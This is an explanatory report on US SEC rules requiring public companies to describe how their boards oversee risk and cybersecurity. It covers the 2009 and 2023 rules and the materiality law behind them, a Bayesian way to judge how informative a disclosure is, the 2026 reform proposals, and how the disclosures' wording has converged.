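# Mandated disclosure of how boards oversee risk, and what it tells outsiders

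## What a board disclosure is and how to tell whether it informs

US companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publicly describe how their boards oversee risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, has required a general description since 2010 and, starting with annual reports filed in 2024, a separate one on cybersecurity. Anyone can read these descriptions free on the SEC's website. It is less clear whether they let an outsider tell which boards oversee risk well. Judging that takes some knowledge of what boards do and of the documents that contain the descriptions, and a way to tell which true statements are also informative.

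### The board and its part in risk

A board of directors is the small group that a company's shareholders elect to supervise it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and reviews the executives' work. Most directors of a large company have no other job there. They meet several times a year and leave much of the detailed work to committees, such as the audit committee, which oversees the accounts.

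Directors therefore deal with risk indirectly. At a bank, risk management is the work of executives and staff, who decide how much to lend to a single borrower, estimate what the bank would lose if house prices fell, and sell positions that have grown too large. The directors are responsible for risk oversight, which means asking whether the lending limits make sense, whether bad news reaches them in time, and what happens when somebody breaks a limit.

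In July 2009 the SEC proposed that companies describe the board's role in "risk management". Commenters replied that management handles risk from day to day and the board oversees management, and the SEC changed the phrase to "risk oversight" in *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements* (2009), the release that adopted the general rule. The distinction matters to anyone reading a filing, because a long account of a company's firewalls describes risk management without showing whether any director would have noticed if the firewalls had been missing.

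### Two documents, both written by the company

Most shareholders do not attend the annual meeting. They authorize someone else, usually management, to vote their shares, and this authority is called a proxy. The SEC's *Annual Meetings and Proxy Requirements* explains that a company asking for proxies must supply a proxy statement, which describes the matters up for a vote. The general description of risk oversight appears there, so shareholders receive it when they are deciding whether to re-elect the directors it describes.

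The cybersecurity description appears in the Form 10-K, the annual report that a company files with the SEC. The 10-K also covers the business, its risks and the audited accounts. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the SEC's guide for investors, notes that in practice the long "Risk Factors" section deals with the risks themselves and not with how the company addresses them, so readers will find little about oversight there.

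In both documents the company describes itself. The SEC sets the topics, and its staff may send comments when a filing looks deficient, but the agency tells investors that it does not vouch for the accuracy of a 10-K. An independent accountant audits the financial statements but gives no opinion on the paragraphs about the board. The main check on those paragraphs is the law against misleading investors, which bars a company from making materially false statements or leaving out material information without which the rest would mislead. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify the 10-K.

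Many kinds of people and organizations read these filings. Pension funds, trade unions, law firms, academics and individual investors were among those who sent the SEC more than 130 letters about its 2009 proposals. Other readers include analysts, fund managers, firms that advise funds on how to vote, and lawyers looking for grounds to sue.

### What "material" means

Much of this body of law depends on what counts as "material", and the standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder and his family and placed five nominees on TSC's board. The two companies then sent shareholders a joint proxy statement recommending that TSC sell all its assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement left out facts about how far National already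 controlled TSC and how favorable the terms were.

The appeals court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found that bar too low and held that a missing fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably have considered it important in deciding how to vote. No one has to prove that the fact would have changed the vote. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that, under a lower bar, managers who feared liability for every minor omission might protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia.

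That worry is now part of SEC policy. In January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins cited Marshall's opinion in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* when he ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for everything in company filings apart from the financial statements. He complained that the rules lead companies to disclose a lot of immaterial information along with what is material.

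### Why outsiders depend on the company's account

A shareholder who wanted to judge a board's oversight directly would ask for its minutes, the papers management sent to the directors, and perhaps permission to sit in on meetings. Companies keep all of this private, often for good reasons. Directors speak more freely without an audience, and the papers contain plans that competitors would like to see. The records normally become public only when a lawsuit or an official inquiry forces their release, usually after something has gone wrong.

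A company's results are a poor substitute for information about how its board oversees risk, because a careless board may go ten years without an accident and a careful one may have an accident in its first year. The rarer and larger the risk, the less a clean record shows about the board, since most companies will have one whatever their directors do.

Outsiders have to rely on the text of the disclosure, and the company chooses its words. In the TSC case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that doubts about materiality should be resolved in favor of shareholders, partly because management controls the content of the proxy statement. That principle helps shareholders who have discovered an omission and gone to court, but it does less for those who are reading the proxy statement and can't tell what is missing.

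### Three purposes of making companies disclose

A regulator can have three aims in requiring boards to describe how they oversee risk: to inform investors, to let shareholders hold directors to account, and to change what boards do.

The case for informing investors rests on how disclosure affects prices and the allocation of capital. In its 2009 cost-benefit analysis, the SEC reasoned that disclosure might help investors evaluate whether a board was exercising appropriate oversight, and that they could then move money toward companies whose boards seemed adequately focused on risk. This works only if readers can detect a difference between the disclosures of good and bad boards.

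Shareholders elect directors, so a description of what the directors undertake to do helps hold them accountable by giving shareholders a basis for voting and something to quote later. If a company has written that a named committee reviews plant safety every quarter, a shareholder can ask after an explosion whether the committee did so. A disclosure may serve this purpose even if nobody learned anything from it when it was published, as long as it commits particular people to particular tasks.

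Disclosure can achieve the third aim, changing conduct, even if nobody reads it. Suppose a company's lawyers are drafting the paragraph on cybersecurity and discover that no committee is responsible for it. The board may assign the job to one that week to avoid publishing the gap. In 2009 the SEC wrote that its amendments were "not intended to drive behavior", but in the same sentence it counted it as a possible benefit if a company re-examined the board's role in risk oversight and made changes.

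These aims can conflict. If a rule shames every company without a risk committee into setting one up, it has changed conduct, perhaps for the better, but investors can no longer use the existence of a committee to identify the companies that already took risk seriously. A disclosure rule that fails to inform readers may therefore still change how boards behave, and evidence of that change doesn't show that readers learned anything.

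The present SEC officially accepts only one of the three justifications, informing investors. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a law firm's survey of the agency's plans, Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure and wants to leave standards of corporate governance to the states. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) also proposes to abolish the federal rule that lets shareholders place their own proposals in a company's proxy statement. Shareholders would still elect directors but would lose one federal means of pressing them between elections. The descriptions of risk oversight may also change, since Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reports that reforms of the business, risk and governance parts of Regulation S-K are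 still to follow. If the descriptions are to be justified only by informing investors, it becomes more important to know whether they do.

### Measuring informational value

A statement is informative to the extent that it should change a reader's estimate of how good a board's oversight is. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the share of companies with good oversight that make the statement, divided by the share of companies with poorer oversight that make it.

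Before reading, the reader holds some odds that the board is a good one (the prior odds). After reading, the reader should hold new odds (the posterior odds). Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 40 of 100 companies have boards that oversee risk well and 60 have boards that do it less well. The odds that a company picked at random has a good board are 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. All 100 proxy statements contain the sentence "The board oversees risk directly and through its committees." Because the sentence is equally common among good boards and the others, its likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them at 2 to 3, so a reader who sees the sentence should still put the probability of a good board at 40%, even though the sentence is true of every company.

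Now suppose that 20 of the 40 companies with good boards, and 15 of the 60 others, add that the head of risk met the directors at every board meeting last year without the chief executive in the room. Companies with good boards are twice as likely to make this statement (one half against one quarter), so it raises the odds of a good board from 2:3 to 4:3, a probability of about 57%. Counting gives the same result, since 20 of the 35 companies that make the statement have good boards. A reader who trusted all 35 would still be wrong about 15 of them. Silence is now informative too. Only 20 of the 65 companies that don't make the statement have good boards, so the reader should lower the probability for them from 40% to about 31%.

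The ratio depends on which other companies make the same statement. If the remaining 65 companies added the sentence next year, the ratio would fall to 1 even though the wording stayed the same. Multiplying the ratios for ten encouraging details in one filing is valid only if the details occur independently of each other among boards of the same quality. They probably do not, since a company with a diligent drafter will tend to include all ten.

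Nobody can compute the ratio directly, because that would require first sorting companies into those with good oversight and those with poor oversight, and outsiders cannot see which are which. Researchers have to use stand-ins for oversight quality, and their results can be no more reliable than the stand-ins.

### Boilerplate, specificity, length and truth

Boilerplate is wording that could appear in almost any company's filing without being false. The SEC recorded that some commenters opposed to the 2009 rule thought the proposal was too vague and likely to produce boilerplate descriptions that would give investors little insight. Such wording might still be informative if only careful companies chose to include it, but a mandate largely removes that possibility because every company has to disclose something.

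In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *Goldman Sachs Group Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* that the generic nature of a misrepresentation is often important evidence of whether it affected the share price, according to SCOTUSblog. Courts should weigh that evidence when they decide whether investors may sue as a group. A company that keeps its wording general therefore tells its readers less and probably also runs less legal risk.

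Specificity is the number of concrete, checkable facts in a text, such as which committee oversees risk, how many times it met, and who reports to whom. It matters chiefly because it makes a good board's disclosure harder for a poor board to imitate. A company whose risk committee met twice risks a lawsuit if it writes "nine times" but not if it writes "regularly." Some checkable facts, such as the name of the committee's chair and the number of its members, are still uninformative because good and poor boards will supply them about equally often.

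Wang (2026), in *SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures*, cites a 2015 survey in which investors put the ideal length of a proxy statement at 25 pages. The average among companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, was 80. In October 2026, answering a newspaper's question after a talk in Atlanta, Atkins called an 80-page section on risk factors "crazy". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump’s sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026) also quotes him as saying that too much disclosure can obscure. He has a point about volume, but cutting pages does not by itself add facts to the pages that remain, and a short generic disclosure is no more informative than a long one.

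Whether a disclosure is true is a separate question from all of these. The sentence in the invented example was generic but true. A detailed sentence can be accurate and still mislead. For example, "The risk committee met twelve times" gives the wrong impression if eleven of the meetings dealt only with the accounts. In Northway's case against TSC, the proxy statement reported an investment bank's favorable opinion of the deal, a concrete and checkable fact. Northway alleged, among other things, that the statement left out unfavorable information from a letter by the same bank. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule, on the record before it, that the omission was materially misleading as a matter of law, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

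## What the 2009 and 2023 rules require and what they leave out

The general duty to describe risk oversight dates from the financial crisis. The SEC proposed it in July 2009, when several large US banks had failed and others were relying on public money. Much of the argument over the causes concerned pay. In its proposal, *Proxy Disclosure and Solicitation Enhancements* (2009), the SEC gave the market turmoil of the previous 18 months as a reason to tell investors more about activities that add to a company's risk. It cited the Financial Stability Forum, an international body of regulators and central banks, which had found that pay at financial firms encouraged disproportionate risk-taking with too little regard for the longer term.

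Risk oversight was one item in a package that also covered pay, directors' backgrounds and pay consultants' conflicts of interest. The commissioners adopted the package by 4 votes to 1 in December 2009, and it took effect on February 28, 2010. Because they voted on the package as a whole, the split does not show what any of them thought of the risk oversight item.

### Item 407(h)

Most of Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K concerns who leads the board. A company must state whether its chief executive also chairs the board and why it considers that arrangement appropriate. If one person holds both jobs, the company must also state whether it has a lead independent director (who chairs meetings of the directors without ties to management) and what that director does.

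The part on risk is a single sentence. It requires companies to disclose the extent of the board's role in overseeing risk, such as how the board carries out that work, and the effect this has on the board's leadership structure.

The SEC left nearly everything else to the companies. It wrote that they could describe oversight by the whole board, a separate risk committee or the audit committee. It added that companies "may want to address" whether the people who supervise day-to-day risk management report to the board or to a committee, or how the directors otherwise hear from them. A reader judging whether bad news reaches the directors would want that information, but the SEC only suggested disclosing it. A company can comply without stating how often its directors discuss risk, which risks they discussed last year, or whether they ever made management change course.

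Most commenters on this part of the proposal supported it, including the AFL-CIO (the federation of US trade unions), CalSTRS (the pension fund for California's teachers), Norges Bank (which manages Norway's oil fund) and the drug company Pfizer. Cleary Gottlieb and Sullivan & Cromwell, two law firms that advise large companies on their filings, were among those who predicted that companies would write boilerplate.

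The SEC replied that risk oversight is a key competence of boards, a point it credited to Norges Bank and an association of risk managers, and that disclosure would help investors understand the board's part in managing risk. These are reasons to care about the subject, but they don't explain why a one-sentence requirement would produce anything better than a one-sentence disclosure.

Commenters had more success with the wording. Honeywell pointed out that "company leadership structure" might lead companies to describe their executives, so the SEC changed the phrase to "board leadership structure". The American Bar Association and the bank JPMorgan wanted to let companies describe the board's role within one comprehensive account of risk management in the annual report, and refer to that account in the proxy statement. They argued that the description would work better as part of that account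 than on its own, but the SEC kept it in the proxy statement.

The SEC also removed a reference to "risk assessment skills" from a neighboring rule on directors' qualifications. Under the final version, a company must explain why each director should serve and mention skill in assessing risk if that was part of the reason, but the company does not have to state whether anyone on its board has the skill.

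### The companion rule on pay and risk

The 2009 package contained another rule about risk, Item 402(s). It covers the pay of all employees, including those below the executives, but applies only if a company's pay policies create risks "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect" on the company. The SEC gave examples of arrangements that might qualify, such as a business unit that carries a large part of the company's risk, or a bonus paid when employees complete a task that leaves the company exposed to risk for years afterward.

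The SEC first proposed that companies discuss pay policies that "may" have a material effect. It raised that threshold after companies and law firms complained that the test was speculative and would produce long, trivial disclosures. The final rule also lets a company consider offsetting controls when deciding whether it has anything to disclose.

Item 402(s) does not require a company that finds no such risk to report that conclusion. Some investors had asked for an explicit statement, but companies such as Honeywell and Pfizer replied that it would be of little use to investors and would expose companies to liability. The SEC sided with the companies. A company's silence may therefore mean that it examined its bonuses carefully and found them safe, or that it hardly looked. Because admitting such a risk would tell readers a great deal, companies have a strong motive to conclude that they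 have none to admit. Item 407(h), by contrast, requires every company to write something, but almost any description satisfies it.

The SEC warned that it did not expect "generic or boilerplate disclosure" of the benefits of a company's incentives when it explained Item 402(s), but it gave no such warning when it explained the final rule on risk oversight.

### The cybersecurity rule

The SEC first tried to deal with cybersecurity without a new rule. In 2011 its staff published guidance on how existing rules might require companies to disclose cyberattacks and the risk of them. In 2018 the commissioners issued guidance that also covered disclosure about the board under Item 407. They wrote that describing how a board engages with management on cybersecurity would help investors assess the board's oversight.

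The SEC decided that this was not enough, and in March 2022 it proposed rules specific to cybersecurity. After receiving more than 150 comment letters, it adopted a scaled-back version in July 2023 by a vote of 3 to 2. The SEC (2023) justified the rules by saying that companies still disclosed too little, that some described attacks more specifically than others, and that some mixed cybersecurity risks with unrelated matters, where investors would struggle to find them. It also cited the growing number and cost of attacks.

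Item 106(b) of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe its processes, if any, for identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks. Item 106(c) deals with the people in charge. Its first part requires the company to "describe the board's oversight of risks from cybersecurity threats", identify any committee or subcommittee responsible for that oversight, and describe how the board or committee learns about the risks.

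The second part of paragraph (c) covers management's role. The SEC listed matters that companies should consider including, such as which managers or management committees are responsible, what expertise they have, how they keep track of incidents, and whether they report to the board. Companies must describe management's role only for material risks. The requirement to describe the board's oversight has no such limit, so a company cannot omit that description on the ground that attacks would do it little harm.

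On board oversight, the 2023 rule covers only risks from cybersecurity threats. The SEC defined such a threat as a potential unauthorized occurrence, on or through a company's information systems, that may harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the data in them. This can include accidents, since the SEC treats the accidental exposure of customer data as unauthorized. It does not include dangerous products or reckless loans, so readers have to rely on Item 407(h) alone to learn how the board oversees those.

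The table compares what the SEC proposed with what it adopted in 2009 and 2023.

| Rule | Subject | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 407(h), 2009 | Risk | The board's role in the "risk management" process | The board's role in "risk oversight" |
| Item 407(h), 2009 | Leadership | The company's leadership structure | The board's leadership structure |
| Item 402(s), 2009 | Pay and risk | Pay policies that "may" have a material effect | Pay policies "reasonably likely" to have a material adverse effect |
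| Item 106(c)(1), 2023 | Who oversees | Whether the whole board, particular directors or a committee is responsible | A description of the board's oversight, and the name of any responsible committee or subcommittee |
| Item 106(c)(1), 2023 | Information | How the board learns about the risks | How the board or committee learns about the risks |
| Item 106(c)(1), 2023 | Frequency | How often the board discusses the subject | Nothing |
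| Item 106(c)(1), 2023 | Wider work | Whether and how the board considers cyber risk in strategy, risk management and financial oversight | Nothing |
| Item 106(c)(2), 2023 | Managers | Responsible managers and their expertise; whether there is a chief information security officer, and that person's superior | Responsible managers and their expertise |
| Item 106(c)(2), 2023 | Reports to the board | Whether and how often managers report | Whether managers report |
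| Item 407(j), 2023 | Directors' expertise | Any cybersecurity expertise on the board | Nothing |

### Why the SEC dropped frequency and expertise

The proposed paragraph on boards would have required companies to disclose how often their directors discussed cybersecurity. Opponents argued that the paragraph was too granular to help investors make decisions, and some proposed a high-level explanation instead. The SEC cut the requirement to streamline the rule. It also mentioned a broader worry that detailed questions might push companies into rigid ways of governing cyber risk. It expected some companies to mention frequency anyway when they described how the board gets its information.

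The number of meetings was the most checkable fact in the proposed paragraph, though it is a crude measure. A board can put cybersecurity on every agenda and discuss it for only five minutes, and companies that have to publish the number have a reason to do so. Because the SEC made the figure optional, a company can write "regularly" instead.

The other main proposal the SEC dropped was Item 407(j), which would have required companies to disclose any cybersecurity expertise among their directors. The SEC did not define expertise but suggested criteria such as work experience and certifications. The proposal also included a safe harbor, under which a director named as an expert would not have greater legal duties than other directors.

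Supporters described expertise on the board as a useful starting point for judging a company's approach, and one wanted the information in order to vote on directors. The opponents had several arguments:

- Directors assess many technical risks without being specialists in them, and cybersecurity is no different.
- The disclosure would push companies to recruit experts, of whom there were too few, and small companies would find it hardest to get one.
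- Money spent on recruiting an expert director might come out of the budget for defending the company's systems.
- Hackers and foreign governments might single out the directors whom companies named as experts.

The SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee, which advises it on investors' interests, also recommended that it reconsider.

After objections, the SEC dropped its proposal to require companies to disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise. It wrote that managers largely design and run cybersecurity, that directors with broad skills often oversee it effectively, and that information about directors' expertise might not be material for every company. It also argued that a company that considers such expertise necessary on its board would probably disclose that under Item 106 anyway.

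That last argument has some merit. If only companies with real expertise on their boards mention it, the mention may be more informative than an answer that every company has to give. But when a company mentions no expert, a reader cannot tell whether the board lacks one or the company's lawyers saw no need to bring it up. A mandatory answer would have distinguished the two cases. Whether boards with an expert oversee risk better is a separate question, and the SEC evidently doubted that they always do.

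Some opponents of the expertise rule suggested other ways for a board to show competence, such as disclosing how often it met the chief information security officer, the executive in charge of protecting the company's systems. The SEC did not adopt that either. It also dropped a proposed requirement to disclose whether a company has such an officer, reasoning that a description of the responsible managers would normally include this.

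### The two board items compared

Even after the cuts, Item 106 requires more than Item 407(h). It requires a company to name the responsible committee, if there is one, and to explain how information reaches the directors. Under Item 407(h), a company may answer in general terms and can choose whether to explain how directors are informed. Item 106 also requires a description of management's role, which Item 407(h) does not, so a reader can at least see who is supposed to tell the board what.

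Several commenters noticed the overlap: one wanted the SEC to delete the board paragraph of Item 106 as a duplicate, and others wanted to move it into Item 407. The SEC kept both requirements, reasoning that Item 407 concerns risk oversight in general and Item 106 concerns a specific risk. It lets companies refer from one document to the other where the text would be the same, although one commenter had warned that such cross-references would lead to "less detail".

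The SEC also refused to let companies put the cybersecurity description in the proxy statement. It wrote that governance information in the proxy statement generally helps shareholders vote, while the cybersecurity description helps investors assess the risk of an investment. Shareholders who want to hold a committee accountable for cybersecurity therefore have to find its name in the 10-K and then turn to the proxy statement to vote on its members.

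Companies must also tag the cybersecurity text in Inline XBRL, a format that lets software find and extract each answer. The SEC wanted readers to be able to compare many companies at once, and to compare a company's current filing with its earlier ones. Item 407(h) does not require tagging, so anyone comparing the descriptions filed under it has to find the passages first.

### Reporting incidents on Form 8-K

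The 2023 rules separately require companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under a new Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce important events between their regular reports. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. That decision may come well after the attack, but the company must make it without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

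The company describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely impact. If some of this is unknown, the company amends the report later. It may delay the filing if the US Attorney General determines that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The SEC had proposed that companies also disclose whether they had fixed the problem, but it narrowed the required content after commenters objected that this could help attackers.

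The disclosure duty covers information systems that a company uses but does not own, because the SEC believes that storing data with a cloud provider would not make a serious breach immaterial to a reasonable investor. The duty can also apply before any harm occurs. If thieves copy a company's designs, the company may be able to foresee the damage long before a competitor uses them.

An incident report gives someone judging a board a particular event on a particular date, which the annual description does not. Suppose a company has written that its security staff promptly inform a committee of serious intrusions, and it later reports in an 8-K that attackers had been in its systems for a year. A reader now has some reason to doubt the arrangements, although a single incident is weak evidence. Item 407(h) includes no similar duty to report particular events.

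### Which companies and filings fall outside

Item 407(h) applies when shareholders are electing directors. It covers proxy statements and the information statements that companies send when shareholders will act without giving proxies. A company that has sold bonds to the public but has no listed shares usually files a 10-K without sending a proxy statement, so it has to describe how its board oversees cybersecurity but not how it oversees risk in general. Foreign companies listed in the United States are mostly exempt from the US proxy rules, but many file annual reports on Form 20-F, to which the SEC added the cybersecurity items. Canadian companies that report under a special US-Canadian arrangement follow Canadian disclosure standards instead.

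Smaller companies get few exemptions from these rules. In 2009 the SEC exempted them from the rule on pay and risk because it thought they were less likely to have the pay schemes that worried it, but it did not exempt them from Item 407(h). In 2023 it refused to exempt them from the cybersecurity rules, arguing that attacks may hurt a small company more than a large one, but it gave them an extra 180 days before they had to start reporting incidents. Issuers of asset-backed securities are exempt from the cybersecurity rules. They are usually legal shells that hold loans or similar assets and own no information systems.

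The rules also don't require these disclosures in the prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public. The prospectus follows Form S-1, which requires parts of Item 407, such as those on director independence, but not paragraph (h). Other parts of the 2009 amendments do apply to registration statements, the filings that contain prospectuses. The Investor Advisory Committee asked the SEC to extend Item 106, on cybersecurity, to registration statements, but the SEC declined in order to limit the burden on companies. It reminded companies to consider, when preparing a prospectus, whether cybersecurity risks were material.

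People who buy shares in an IPO may therefore have no description of the board's risk oversight until the company sends its first proxy statement and files its first 10-K, although a company can volunteer one earlier. The SEC is stricter on this point with investment funds, which must describe the board's role in risk oversight in their registration forms as well as in their proxy statements.

Both rules apply only to companies that report to the SEC. A private company that has not listed its shares or otherwise become subject to SEC reporting does not have to describe its board to the public, however large it is and whatever harm it could do.

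### The position in December 2026

Both board items are still in force, and the SEC has not singled out either for amendment in the proposals it has published so far under its review of Regulation S-K. Mintz's *SEC Proposes Executive And Director Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three "pillars" of Atkins's reform of company disclosure. The first is a May 2026 proposal to simplify the categories that determine how much each company must disclose, and the second is a November proposal for new rules on executive pay. The third is the pending reform of the business, risk and governance rules, which by subject would include Items 106 and 407. The SEC was still working on it in late November, according to Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026).

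The May proposal would require the fullest disclosure only from companies with a market value of at least $2 billion. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies fall below that threshold. A&O Shearman lists the main kinds of relief these companies would get, such as exemptions from an auditor's report on their financial controls and from shareholder votes on executive pay. The list includes neither of the board oversight disclosures.

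The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would amend six items of Regulation S-K. It would reorganize Item 402 throughout, which contains the 2009 requirement on pay and risk. It would not amend Item 106 or Item 407, which contains the board requirement that the SEC adopted alongside the pay requirement.

One proposed change that bears on risk would require most companies to disclose the pay of only the chief executive and the chief financial officer, instead of five or more executives as they do now. A bank could then keep private what it pays the head of a very profitable trading division, and incentives in such units were among those that worried the SEC in 2009. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) expects that investors may press some companies to keep disclosing the pay of highly paid business unit heads.

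Comments on the pay proposal are due by January 19, 2027, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). If the SEC adopts it in 2027, companies whose financial year is the calendar year would first have to comply in their proxy statements for 2029.

The SEC has already moved to abolish the climate disclosure rules it adopted in March 2024. They included an item on board oversight, Item 1501 of Regulation S-K, which was closely modeled on Item 106. It would have required a company to describe the board's oversight of climate risks, identify any responsible committee, and explain how the directors learned about the risks. If the company had disclosed a climate target, it would also have had to describe whether and how the board oversaw progress toward it.

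No company ever had to comply with the rules. States and private parties sued, the SEC suspended the rules while the case was pending, and in March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending them. On May 29, 2026, it proposed to rescind them completely. According to the National Law Review (2026), the SEC reasoned that the rules exceeded its legal authority, that their costs outweighed their benefits, and that they required detailed disclosures from companies regardless of their particular risks. The comment period ended on August 3.

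Parts of that argument could apply to Item 106, which also singles out one risk and requires every company to address it. But the climate rules would have cost far more to follow. They would have required some companies to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and have outsiders check the figures, whereas Item 106 requires a company to describe arrangements it already has.

### The dispute over prescriptive rules

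Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard, which would mean fewer compulsory details and more judgment by companies. When it announced the pay proposal, the SEC (2026) argued that this would make disclosures clearer and shorter and cut costs that bring investors no matching benefit. Atkins has called the existing pay rules a "Frankenstein patchwork", according to the National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* (2026). His larger aim is to persuade more companies to go public. The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997. The SEC added in its climate proposal that investors and analysts often demand more information than the rules require, and that it expects companies to keep supplying it.

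When the SEC consulted on pay disclosure in 2025, investors supported the existing rules more than companies did, according to Morrison Foerster, although they agreed that the disclosures were repetitive and that share awards were hard to follow. The firm also expects that if companies use their own judgment, practice may differ between industries and between companies, which would make comparison harder. Companies may also gain less than they hope from a general rule, because they would have to defend each decision to leave something out instead of showing that they followed a detailed list. Morrison Foerster suggests that their legal risk may shift from errors of format to material omissions.

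The best evidence against relying on general principles comes from the SEC. Between 2011 and 2023 it left cybersecurity disclosure to the general rules, with guidance on how to apply them, and concluded that companies were still disclosing too little. This evidence is limited because the SEC presented it while arguing for a new rule, and because most of it concerned the reporting of attacks rather than the role of boards.

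The dispute is partly irrelevant to the two board items. Item 407(h) contains no tables, thresholds or lists of compulsory facts to cut, and the law firms that opposed it in 2009 complained that it was too vague. The SEC took most of the prescriptive detail out of Item 106 before adopting it. If the SEC repealed both items, companies would decide for themselves whether to describe their boards' oversight. Shortening the items would save companies very little and leave investors with even fewer facts to check. A&O Shearman notes that the current presidential administration is entering its last two years and that, judging by recent transitions, the reforms may not outlast it.

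## How companies write the disclosure and why the wording converges

Item 407(h) let companies choose their own wording, and the disclosures varied considerably in the first season of filings. By 2025 most large companies were using the same outline. Several pressures led them to it, and most of those pressures affect a company with an excellent board as much as one with a poor board.

### The first filings, in 2010

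In April 2010 the law firm Akin Gump randomly sampled 50 large US companies in the S&P 500 that had filed proxy statements since the rule took effect. Of these companies, 92% included a separate section on risk oversight, according to *A Survey of Recent Proxy Statement Disclosures*, a summary by NC State's Enterprise Risk Management Initiative.

Of the companies, 52% named both the board and its committees as responsible for risk oversight, 34% named one or more committees, and 8% named the whole board. Just over half used the term "enterprise risk management", and 42% described risk oversight as an integral part of the board's work on strategy. About a quarter said that management handles risk and the board oversees it. This is true of US companies in general, so a reader learns nothing from it about a particular board.

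Item 402(s) requires no statement from a company whose pay policies create no serious risk. Even so, 74% of the sample said that their pay policies did not encourage unnecessary risk or have a material adverse effect, and such statements had become normal within weeks. Companies' lawyers may have feared that silence would look like an admission once other companies had made the statement.

The accounting and advisory firm Deloitte read about 400 proxy statements from the same year. According to the summary in the NC State ERM Initiative's *Board Risk Oversight*, most boards described risk oversight as a matter for all the directors, but in more than half of the companies the audit committee was in charge of it. Both can be true if the committee does the detailed work and reports back, though a reader may struggle to tell from this wording who would notice a problem first.

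Deloitte also found the companies fairly open in 2010 about how often their boards reviewed major risks, and it suggested that boards might want to do so more often. Frequency is checkable, and the SEC later proposed requiring companies to disclose it for cybersecurity, but then dropped the requirement. Because companies that volunteered the frequency were advised to increase it, a cautious drafter has a reason to write "regularly" the next time instead of stating how often.

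Neither Akin Gump nor Deloitte found a standard format. Akin Gump noted that the length and placement of the discussions varied widely, and Deloitte saw real differences in how boards approached risk oversight.

### The format in 2025

Shaughnessy, in *A Revamp of Risk Oversight Disclosures*, reviewed 2025 proxy statements for Labrador, a firm that advises companies on these documents. By then the risk oversight disclosures had largely settled into three parts. A company typically starts with a matrix showing which risks the board, its committees and management each look after. It then describes its enterprise risk management program and ends with longer passages on the board's oversight of the most significant risks, plus a separate section on sustainability.

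Among the S&P 100, an index of some of the largest US companies, 75% used a table or graphic to show how they divided responsibility for risks. Seventy percent had a section or callout on the board's oversight of environmental, social and governance matters (ESG), and 56% gave an overview of the risk management process, including the periods over which they assess risks. Only 16% had a table or graphic on selected areas such as cybersecurity. In *Risk Management*, a note for corporate lawyers about the Labrador review, Jenkins (2026) wrote that the disclosures "have fallen into a bit of a rut".

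Akin Gump and Labrador counted different things in different groups of companies, so their figures can't show how far the wording has converged. But Akin Gump found no common format in 2010, and Labrador found a format that most large companies share.

A matrix matches each risk to a committee, so after an accident shareholders can see which directors were responsible for overseeing that risk. It does little to distinguish companies before an accident, because a board that never discusses plant safety can list it under a committee as easily as a board that discusses it every month.

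The prose around the matrix is often vaguer. After a long section on risk oversight, the 2025 proxy statement of the health insurer UnitedHealth Group states that "[s]ustainability serves as our foundation for strategic long-term growth." It is hard to imagine evidence that would disprove this. Shaughnessy calls the proxy statement of the arms maker Lockheed Martin a perennial favorite, and one of its headings reads "We integrate sustainability governance through a risk-management lens." A reader learns the company's attitude from this heading, but no facts about a committee, a meeting or a person.

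Some companies give readers more to check. The industrial company Fortive organizes its matrix by category of risk and lists the directors' relevant expertise alongside the responsibilities of the board and its committees. Shareholders can compare the claimed expertise with the directors' biographies elsewhere in the proxy statement. American Express names the management committees below the board's own, so readers can at least trace how information is supposed to reach the board. Boeing's graphic includes all employees and mentions their annual training, but these details concern risk management and don't show what the directors do with the information they receive.

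Companies quickly add new subjects to the standard disclosure. Shaughnessy cites a review by the accounting firm EY, which found that 48% of Fortune 100 companies named artificial intelligence among the risks their boards oversee. Some companies devote a section to it, but most list it with other risks.

### How researchers measure boilerplate

A computer cannot easily test whether a sentence is boilerplate, so researchers measure a proxy, such as how much of a text also appears elsewhere.

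One common measure is cosine similarity, which Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Tightly Contested Governance Proposals on Firms’ Narrative Disclosures*, use to compare a company's 10-K with its own earlier ones. The computer turns each document into a list of word counts, with one entry for every word that occurs in either document. It treats the two lists as arrows in a space with many dimensions and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

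cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A · B multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the products. |A| is the length of the first arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared counts, and |B| is the same for the second. The result is 1 if both documents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

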